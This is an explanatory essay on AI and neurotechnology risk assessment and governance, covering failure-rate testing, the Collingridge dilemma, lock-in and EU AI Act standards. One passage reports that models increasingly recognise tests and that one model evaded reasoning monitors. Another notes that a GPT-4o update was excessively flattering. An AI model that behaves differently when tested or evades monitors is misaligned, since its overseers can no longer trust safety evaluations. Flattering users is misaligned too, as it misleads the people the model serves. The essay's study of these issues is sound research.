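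Where records are missing, researchers ask experts to estimate probabilities. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts judged how likely each of 24 groups of AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carried on as before, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 groups. It was highest, at 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. With practical safeguards in place, the average still exceeded 10 per cent for five groups and 5 per cent for all 24.

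Saeri and colleagues present these figures as beliefs, not measured frequencies. The figures are hard to combine because the risks overlap by an unknown amount. An AI-designed biological weapon, for example, belongs to at least two of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all the risks overlapped completely, it would be 21.5 per cent. The survey is therefore a better guide to which risks experts worry about most than to the total risk.

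### What a test without failures can show

An assessor with no theory of how a model fails can still test it many times and count the failures. If there are none, a formula called the rule of three gives the highest plausible failure rate.

Suppose the true probability of failure is p and the tests are independent. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest value they cannot reject satisfies:

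(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n tests produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate p is roughly 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, that allows up to about 300,000 failures a day. If a surgeon operates on 20 patients without a complication, the exact upper limit on the complication rate is about 14 per cent, or one in seven.

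This kind of testing cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. To confirm aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight-hours, engineers would have to run an aircraft for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

The rule also holds only if the tests represent real use. A developer may test a model mostly in English, although Ziosi and colleagues report that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. Attackers also use models differently from ordinary users, because they deliberately search for requests that make a model fail. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from leading companies. A failure rate of one in a million ordinary conversations offers little protection if an attacker can find the failure in an afternoon and post it online.

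### Why testing is getting harder

Tests can become too easy to measure what a model can do. METR measures ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. By then the best models could do nearly all of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is little help to an assessor who needs to know whether a model can work alone for a whole week.

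METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. At the original rate, time horizons would grow eightfold in a year, and a safety margin that allows for one doubling would last four months. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

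The time-horizon scale, which measures tasks by how long they take people, is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Abilities are harder to score when there is no clear right answer. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Relying on the opinions of a few specialists, as this result does, is slower and less repeatable than checking whether a program runs.

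Another problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that this had become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. According to Mowshowitz's list of highlights from the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that developers should assume future versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence does not establish that they will, since mentioning a test in written reasoning is only a sign of recognition, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently.

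If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rule of three becomes less informative. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests but recognises 99 per cent of them, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the highest plausible failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100. At a billion uses a day, the limit rises from 300,000 failures a day to 30 million. More tests of the same kind help little. Developers can make tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings or monitor it in real use, but monitoring finds failures only after they have begun.

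### Brain devices

The Red Book steps fit a brain implant much better than they fit a language model. An implant has a stated purpose and a known number of users, and the strength of its electrical pulses serves as a dose. Medical device manufacturers generally follow the international standard ISO 14971. They describe the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. In an implant that stimulates the brain, for example, cracked insulation could let current reach the wrong tissue and cause a seizure. Manufacturers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is and reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protective features or, as a last resort, warnings. They weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit and keep collecting information after the device is sold.

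The main difficulty in assessing the risk of brain implants is the small number of patients. In 2023 Rubin and colleagues reported on 14 people who had received BrainGate, an experimental implant that reads signals from the surface layers of the brain, between 2004 and 2021. Over a combined 12,203 days they recorded six serious adverse events related to the device but no infections inside the skull. With so few patients, the risk of such an infection could still be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Counting days instead of patients gives an upper limit of about 9 per cent a year. This assumes the risk is the same every day, which may be roughly true of infection but not of tissue damage that builds up over decades.

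ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Depression after brain stimulation meets this definition, but a user's doubt about whether an action was their own meets it only if someone classes that doubt as damage to health. The standard can address hackers who tamper with an implant and injure the patient, but a company that lawfully keeps and analyses years of brain recordings has not caused harm in this sense. The standard mostly does not apply to gaming headsets without a medical purpose.

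Medical risk management also depends on the manufacturer staying in business. The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave blind people limited vision. More than 350 people received it. The company stopped supporting the implant around 2020 because of financial trouble, leaving some users with a device in their eye that nobody could repair. An engineer can list this danger in advance, but listing it does not fund repairs after the company has gone.

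### The nuclear and aviation precedents

Defenders of numerical risk assessment point out that other industries also began with little data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, before any large commercial reactor had melted down. The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the study. His team drew event trees, which show what could happen after an initial fault such as a broken pipe. For each safety system they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to possible causes, such as a dead pump or a closed valve. Industry had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and the team used the trees to combine these rates into an estimate of one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

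Reviewers concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's reactor study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Since then, five reactors have melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, though many of the world's reactors differ from the two designs Rasmussen examined. The study was better at finding weak points. Regulators had concentrated on the risk that a very large pipe would rupture, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the overall risk. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread the situation and part of the core melted.

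Aviation's limit of one in a billion has an even rougher origin. Engineers started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1 in a billion

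These precedents support numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which can draw on records of individual steps. They also help with brain implants, because the implants' batteries and leads resemble those of pacemakers. They give less support for estimating how often a language model will behave dangerously, because nobody can divide the model into parts with known failure rates, the way Rasmussen's team divided a reactor. The American aviation regulator's 1988 guidance excluded software from its probability calculations because engineers could not tell how many errors remained after testing. Regulators instead rely on strict rules for how companies write and check aircraft software.

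A rough estimate can still rule out an option. Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to set drug doses without a human check and will tolerate one serious error in 100,000. To support using the model, the hospital would need about 300,000 representative tests without a serious error. But if the model makes five serious errors in the first 10,000 tests, the hospital can reject it at once, because the true error rate is almost certainly more than ten times the limit. The rejection holds even if the model recognizes tests and behaves better during them, because it would then do even worse in use.

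The same asymmetry applies to tests of dangerous abilities. A model that completes a hacking task can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

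## Acting early without knowledge or late without control

A developer can test an AI model for dangerous abilities only after training it, and doctors learn an implant's complication rate only after operating on many patients. By then companies have spent their money and customers rely on the product. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

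### The Collingridge dilemma

The dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change (the information problem), and by the time they are plain, people have little power to change it (the power problem). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could still have altered it easily, but nobody could foresee smog or lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but by then whole cities had grown up around driving.

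Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the dilemma as a government's choice between predicting harm, which fails because early predictions are unreliable, and reacting to harm as it appears, which fails because the technology has by then become hard to change. Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to escape the dilemma through better prediction, as most people had. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, and advised decision-makers to choose the option they could most easily correct. In his terms, a decision is "highly corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can soon undo.

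As Genus and Stirling show in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knew what a correction would cost, because abandoning them wastes less money. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

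He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers use more electricity because supply is plentiful, and the planners conclude that their forecast was right. At each step, building too little looks like the costlier mistake, so alternatives such as energy efficiency are never fairly tested.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money. A few large power stations may produce cheaper electricity than many small ones, so a country that builds small ones to keep its options open may pay more every year for flexibility it never uses.

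### The pacing problem

People often confuse the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology changes faster than law. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes how gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts leave some technologies under obsolete rules and others without meaningful rules. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more emphasis on society and an implied remedy of controlling technologies while they are young.

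A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma. In 1908 it would not have known to restrict leaded petrol, which nobody had yet invented. Today it could ban cars immediately, but millions of people would have no way to get to work. A pacing problem can also exist without the dilemma. Regulators already know that some gaming headsets escape the rules for medical devices, and the makers could probably adapt to new rules easily. If this gap stays open, slow lawmaking is a better explanation than ignorance or lock-in.

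Thierer's summary also misstates Collingridge's remedy as pre-emptive control. Collingridge thought nobody could predict well enough to exercise such control. He drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who defended "muddling through" by small, reversible steps. Thierer ends his essay by predicting that society will muddle through, so his view is closer to Collingridge's than he suggests.

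Slow lawmaking can be an advantage when knowledge is poor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. If so, faster lawmaking would produce more rules based on guesses, and some would be hard to remove.

### How technologies become locked in

A technology becomes locked in through several mechanisms that reinforce one another. The simplest is sunk investment. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run. Before construction, a safer alternative has to cost less than building and running the data centre, but afterwards it has to cost less than running it alone, because the owner cannot recover the $10 billion.

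Complementary products also make a technology harder to change. Petrol stations, repair shops and suburbs all depend on the car, just as thousands of applications may depend on one company's AI model. Users form habits and learn skills that they would have to replace. The people who profit from the technology have the money and motive to lobby against restrictions. Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that they often win at first because an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and shared.

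The textbook case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter in the late 1860s and early 1870s so that the metal typebars would jam less often. By the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only about 5,000 machines with this layout. Rival machines without typebars soon appeared, and one offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, had developed on QWERTY machines. Typists learned the layout that most employers owned, and employers kept buying it because most typists knew it. Changing keyboards was cheaper than retraining typists, so the rival makers adopted QWERTY.

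David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Each ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 500 of each, another red ball raises the chance by only about 0.05 percentage points. Early chance events therefore matter far more than later ones. In this simple version, the two colours usually settle at some mixture. If being more common gives a colour a large enough extra advantage, one colour eventually makes up nearly all the balls, and nobody can predict which.

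David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout saved enough time to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in 1990. August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, was then a naval officer and had probably been involved in the tests. A government study in 1956 also found no advantage in retraining typists. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* goes further and concludes that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and machines of their time.

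The critics have seriously weakened the claim that QWERTY is inferior, but they have not shown that it would be easy to replace. For a regulator, lock-in means that a technology is hard to replace. Railway gauge is a less disputed example. *Path Dependence* notes that new railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another. Any disadvantage of QWERTY also falls on the typists and employers who use it. A technology that harms outsiders, for example by polluting the air, can need changing even when it suits its users.

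### Whether to act or wait

A simple calculation shows what the dilemma means for a decision. Suppose that restricting a technology now would cost 10, in billions of dollars or any other unit, and would prevent all the harm. There is a 20 per cent chance that the technology will prove harmful. If it does, society will pay C to correct it later, including the damage done in the meantime. On average, waiting costs:

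0.2 × C

Acting now and waiting cost the same when C is 50. If C is 60, waiting costs 12, so the government should act now. If C is 30, waiting costs 6, so it should wait.

Early on, however, the government knows neither the chance of harm, because of the information problem, nor the cost of correction, which depends on how many people will adopt the technology and what they will build around it. The table gives the average cost of waiting under some plausible guesses for these two numbers. For comparison, restricting now costs 10.

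| Chance of harm | Correction costs 30 | Correction costs 60 | Correction costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 per cent | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 40 per cent | 12 | 24 | 48 |

Five of the nine results favour acting and four favour waiting. Informed people can disagree by this much, since the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed eightfold in the 2022 tournament.

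The calculation also overstates the case for early action because it assumes that the restriction works. A government that does not know how a technology will cause harm may restrict the wrong thing. If C is 60 and the restriction prevents only half the expected harm, acting costs 10 plus half of 12, or 16 in total, compared with 12 for waiting. The restriction has to prevent at least five-sixths of the expected harm to justify its cost. Winickoff and Pfotenhauer add that early intervention can close off technical options before anyone has explored them, so the cost of acting may exceed 10.

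Collingridge's advice amounts to a third option. Suppose a more flexible design costs 2 now and reduces the later cost of correction from 60 to 30. The total is then 2 plus 6, or 8, which beats both restricting at 10 and waiting at 12. Croy's main objection is that nobody knows early on what flexibility will cost either. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that they would need monitoring or had the means to do it. In the example, flexibility is the best choice only if it costs less than 4.

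Croy is right that the advice to "stay flexible" does not settle how much a government should spend. His objection is weaker when a cheap precaution protects against many different mistakes. An off switch, for example, is useful whatever goes wrong, and its price does not depend on a forecast. Collingridge would have rejected the whole calculation because he did not think people could put sensible probabilities on the effects of a new technology. However, the Bayesian objection applies to him as well.

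### Four hard cases

Hosted models, which run on their developer's own servers, are the easiest AI systems to correct. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In Collingridge's terms, the release was a highly corrigible decision because users noticed the fault at once and the old version was still available.

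Even here, users' habits made withdrawal harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, some users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Quick withdrawal also helps only when the harm appears quickly. If a model slowly weakened its users' ability to write or judge for themselves, the company might not learn of it for years, and switching the model off would not restore their skills.

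A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can no longer withdraw the model, and once thousands of people have copies, a court cannot recall them either. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further, which may remove its safeguards. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it.

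Governments may still be able to protect the likely targets after a model is published, for example by repairing vulnerable software. But keeping the model on the company's servers is more cautious, because the company can still publish it next year and cannot reverse the decision once it has. The delay deprives researchers and small firms of whatever they would have done with the model in the meantime.

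An economy comes to rely on AI without any comparable moment of decision. A hospital that uses one supplier's model to summarise records can usually switch suppliers. If every hospital, bank and ministry has reorganised its work around such models, and the staff who used to do the work have left, these institutions can still replace any one supplier but not AI as a whole. Barnett expects the visible drawbacks of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, and notes that investors have already committed large sums on the assumption of further progress. Data centres could produce a new version of the hedging circle, in which companies build capacity for expected demand and then look for uses to fill it. Barnett also acknowledges that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI, which would make restraint easier.

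The retinal implants that Second Sight stopped supporting reverse the usual pattern. The technology as a whole was easy to abandon, but individual patients were locked in. Each had an electrode array fixed inside the eye that depended on a camera in a pair of glasses and a processor worn on the body. Removing the implant required more surgery.

Ignorance is a poor excuse here because the company's financial trouble was foreseeable. Before the first operation, regulators could have required the company to set up a reserve fund, or to release technical documents if support ended. Afterwards, such conditions would have achieved little because the company had no money to meet them. Published designs would have helped these patients because others could have used them without the maker's consent, which is also why published model weights are hard to control.

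### *The Closing Window*

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *The Closing Window* applies the power problem to governments, examining whether they could still restrain AI if they later concluded that further development was too dangerous.

Barnett imagines restraint as an international agreement that forbids training runs above a certain amount of computation. States would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, which would reduce the economic cost.

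The paper then lists 15 developments that could defeat such an agreement, and rates how easily governments could reverse each. Four are reversible, among them companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse: progress in algorithms, new methods that need much less computation, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can spread by itself.

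Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. If the trend continued, a single chip could train it in the same time after about eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two at the fast rate. Counting chips would then no longer work. Governments are unsure how long they have until then, because the slow rate would give them almost four times as long as the fast one.

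Barnett also argues that the point of no return can come before a model's release. Training normally leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no one can reliably prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. A hosted model may therefore be easy to withdraw from customers but impossible to eliminate with certainty.

Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or which model will be the first to cross the line. Barnett concludes that governments should act before they have clear signals. The proposals include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring companies to report on their models, and opening talks between the United States and China. These measures would not halt AI development. They resemble the 2 spent on flexibility in the earlier example, except that the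 money preserves governments' ability to act rather than changing the technology's design.

The argument is persuasive about published weights and algorithms, since people cannot unlearn a method or recall a file. It is weaker as a guide to timing. If a point of no return comes without warning, the argument supports acting early in every year, including years when that would be a mistake. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them, and the ratings of reversibility are informed judgements, not measurements. Barnett also counts AI companies' influence among the threats to restraint, yet recommends that small buyers rent computing power from a few large providers, some of which are AI companies. The case is strongest for cheap measures that are useful under many forecasts, such as knowing where the large clusters of chips are.

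### Gradual knowledge and partial control

The dilemma is starkest if people suddenly learn a technology's effects just as they lose control of it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" meant. Croy argues that most technologies lie in between, where people can make some reliable predictions. An electric car in 1990 was new in one sense, but engineers could forecast its effects far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908.

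If knowledge and control change gradually, whether to act or wait depends on which changes faster. Suppose the cost of correction starts at 10 and doubles every two years, and the chance of harm is again 20 per cent. If the harm would become visible after two years, correction would cost 20, so waiting would cost 4 on average. If it would take six years, correction would cost 80 and waiting would cost 16 on average. Restricting at once, at a cost of 10, is better only if the harm would stay hidden for more than about 4.6 years. A government can therefore improve its position by detecting harm sooner, even if it cannot slow adoption.

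Parson reviewed several decades of environmental and safety regulation and found that knowledge and control vary from case to case. If a new factory uses an unfamiliar process but emits a familiar pollutant, regulators already know the danger. Rare nuclear accidents are poorly understood, but control over nuclear power is strong because a limited number of competent organisations run the plants and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. In Parson's view, a newly discovered way of causing harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

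This framework separates the risks of neurotechnology quite well. Doctors largely understand how implants cause infection and tissue damage, and surgeons control who receives one. The effects of brain recordings on privacy depend on what employers, insurers and advertisers choose to do with the recordings. Parson puts AI in one of the hardest groups, technologies so varied and loosely defined that a rule aimed at "AI" is likely to cover too much or too little. The framework supports the OECD argument for such cases, but not as a general law about new technology.

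Genus and Stirling report another objection, that Collingridge treated technology as a machine that society controls from outside, when engineers, users and officials keep reshaping it together. They think his language of "control" sounds more deterministic than he intended. They also think the small steps he preferred may be too slow for a problem such as climate change that calls for rapid and widespread action.

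Lock-in also rarely affects every part of a technology equally. Americans kept the car but removed lead from petrol and fitted cleaner exhausts. A country that cannot do without AI may still be able to change how hosted models behave, what records their operators keep and which decisions people leave to the models. When a model's weights are published, a government can regulate the companies that use it openly, but has little control over someone who runs a copy in private.

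## Product standards for AI and neurotechnology

A government can require AI companies to keep records or leave certain decisions to people, but engineers then need to know how detailed the records must be and what counts as a human decision. In the EU, much of that detail comes from harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

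### The European method

The EU has worked this way since 1985. Before then, governments had tried to agree on technical details product by product, which could take years. Now legislators write only "essential requirements" into a law and leave the details to standards bodies. The European Commission explained the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI it works as follows:

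1. The European Parliament and the member states' governments pass a law with essential requirements. Under the AI Act, for example, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee them.
2. The Commission asks one or more recognised bodies to write the standards. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
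3. Experts draft the standards by consensus in a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
4. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.
5. Authorities presume that a company which follows the cited standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but that usually means more work and less certainty. The presumption of compliance is valuable because, for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. If a cited standard proves inadequate, Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

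The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that other laws already regulate, such as the software in robot-assisted surgery. Others are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring people's credit.

Product standards assume that a product has fixed boundaries, a stated purpose and a settled state of the art. An electrical plug meets these conditions because the plug sold in shops is the same as the one tested in the laboratory, its purpose is clear, and engineers have long agreed on how to test it. A hosted language model, by contrast, may change several times a year and rely on other companies' software while running. Its users decide what it is for. Specialists are still developing ways to test it, and the tests soon become outdated as models improve.

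### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the two bodies missed that deadline too.

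Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without any harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national enforcement authorities.

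The Official Journal records Parliament's position on this amendment on 16 June 2026 and the decision of the Council, which represents the governments, on 29 June. Parliament's timeline wrongly dates the adoption to 29 May. The regulation is dated 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She thinks that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the requirements does not reduce them.

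People who want strict rules have a different reason to worry, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can go on selling copies without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launches a CV sorter in November 2027 could sell the same version to private employers for years. Each month of delay lets more systems qualify for this exemption, which gives their makers a reason not to improve them. The exemption will matter less for software that companies redesign often.

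CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost 41 months after the Commission's request. The standard's legal effect is narrow, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". It covers the quality management system that providers need under Article 17 of the EU AI Act. A company that makes CV-sorting software can follow the standard and gain a presumption that its procedures are adequate, but not that the software is accurate, secure or free of bias.

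In October the standards for those other requirements were still in development, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers the makers of these models to the voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of compliance.

The delay is partly a pacing problem. The committee works by consensus, began before legislators had finished the law, and had only two years to write a whole family of standards. It also had to standardise methods that researchers had not settled. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, so the missed deadlines are only modest evidence that AI is too immature for standards.

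The procedure is still so slow that a standard naming particular tests of ability could be out of date before the Commission cited it. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every six months, which is slower than METR's measurements suggest, it grows more than a hundredfold in 41 months.

### One model with thousands of purposes

If a bank trains a model only to predict which borrowers will default, evaluators can test it on past loans kept out of the training data and compare its predictions with what happened. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, identify three advantages of such a test: it has an obvious target, it covers the situations in which the system will be used, and other evaluators can repeat it.

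A general-purpose model has no single task to test. Evaluators use sets of questions that are supposed to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but the scores often don't predict well how the model will perform on the work people give it. Testing each use separately would take many more tests. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate for one use is below 1 in 1,000. Covering 1,000 uses would take about 3 million tests, and the developer might have to repeat them after a major update.

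The same model can also cause very different harms, such as an unsuitable children's story, an invented precedent in a legal brief or a security flaw in computer code. Regulators who write rules for the model itself can base them only on features that all its applications share, such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that such rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and recommend regulating uses and their effects instead.

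Under the high-risk part of the AI Act, responsibility largely falls on whoever gives the system a high-risk purpose. A company that builds a CV sorter on someone else's model must agree in writing with the supplier on the information and access it needs. If an employer turns a ready-made chatbot into a CV sorter, the employer legally becomes the provider. Under the amended text the European Union adopted in 2026, the chatbot's maker must then share technical documents, disclose known ways the system fails and allow testing.

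But the maker does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which an AI company can do with a sentence in its terms of use. An employer who ignores that sentence takes on the duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

The amended Act relies less on the maker's stated purpose when physical safety is at risk. An AI component of a product counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, even if the maker describes it as a convenience.

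Regulating uses also does little about people who hide their use. A criminal who wants help breaking into a network will not submit the plan for assessment, and if the model's weights are public, no supplier can refuse the request. For dangerous abilities like this, the model may be the last point where a regulator can intervene, even though its size and the computing power used to train it are crude measures of danger.

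### Rights in technical standards

CEN and CENELEC have long experience with electrical and mechanical safety, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. They doubted that these bodies had the expertise to interpret fundamental rights, and noted that consumer groups and other campaigners had little power in them.

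Credit scoring shows why the task is difficult. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 200 in group A and 100 in group B would default. A scoring system rejects 80 per cent of the would-be defaulters in each group. Of the people it rejects in each group, 80 per cent would have defaulted. The system treats the groups alike by both measures, but it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the reliable borrowers in group A (40 of 800) and 2.2 per cent of those in group B (20 of 900).

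Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless the predictions become perfect. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the measures obey a formula:

rate of wrongful rejection = d/(1 − d) × (1 − c)/c × s

Here d is the share of the group that would default, c is the share of rejections that are correct, and s is the share of future defaulters that the system catches. If two groups have the same c and s but different d, their rates of wrongful rejection must also differ.

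A committee can define each measure of fairness exactly, but whoever chooses which one to equalise across groups is deciding who will bear the errors. In discrimination cases, courts look beyond any single number and consider, for example, whether a lender had a legitimate aim and could have achieved it with less harm.

Even measuring bias raises a question of rights, because a company can compare error rates between ethnic groups only if it knows people's ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let companies process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data would not suffice. Companies must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

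Standards can still put part of a right into practice. The European accessibility standard EN 301 549, which helps disabled people use websites and software, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. A simple program can check this. The rule is useful because people broadly agree on what makes text readable, though it does not settle every dispute about access.

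In 2024, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed "ethical disclosure by default" in response to the wider problem. Standards would specify which tests a company must run and which results it must publish, and people closer to each use would decide what was acceptable. In the lending example, the company would report all three measures for each group, and the bank and its regulator would choose between them. Technical committees are better suited to setting these requirements than to deciding what fairness means. The approach works only if the people who receive the results have the power and knowledge to reject the system, and a small employer buying a CV sorter may have neither.

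The committee's membership is also in dispute. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations. In July it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. Officials replied to the May request in late August that they had no documents showing the affiliations.

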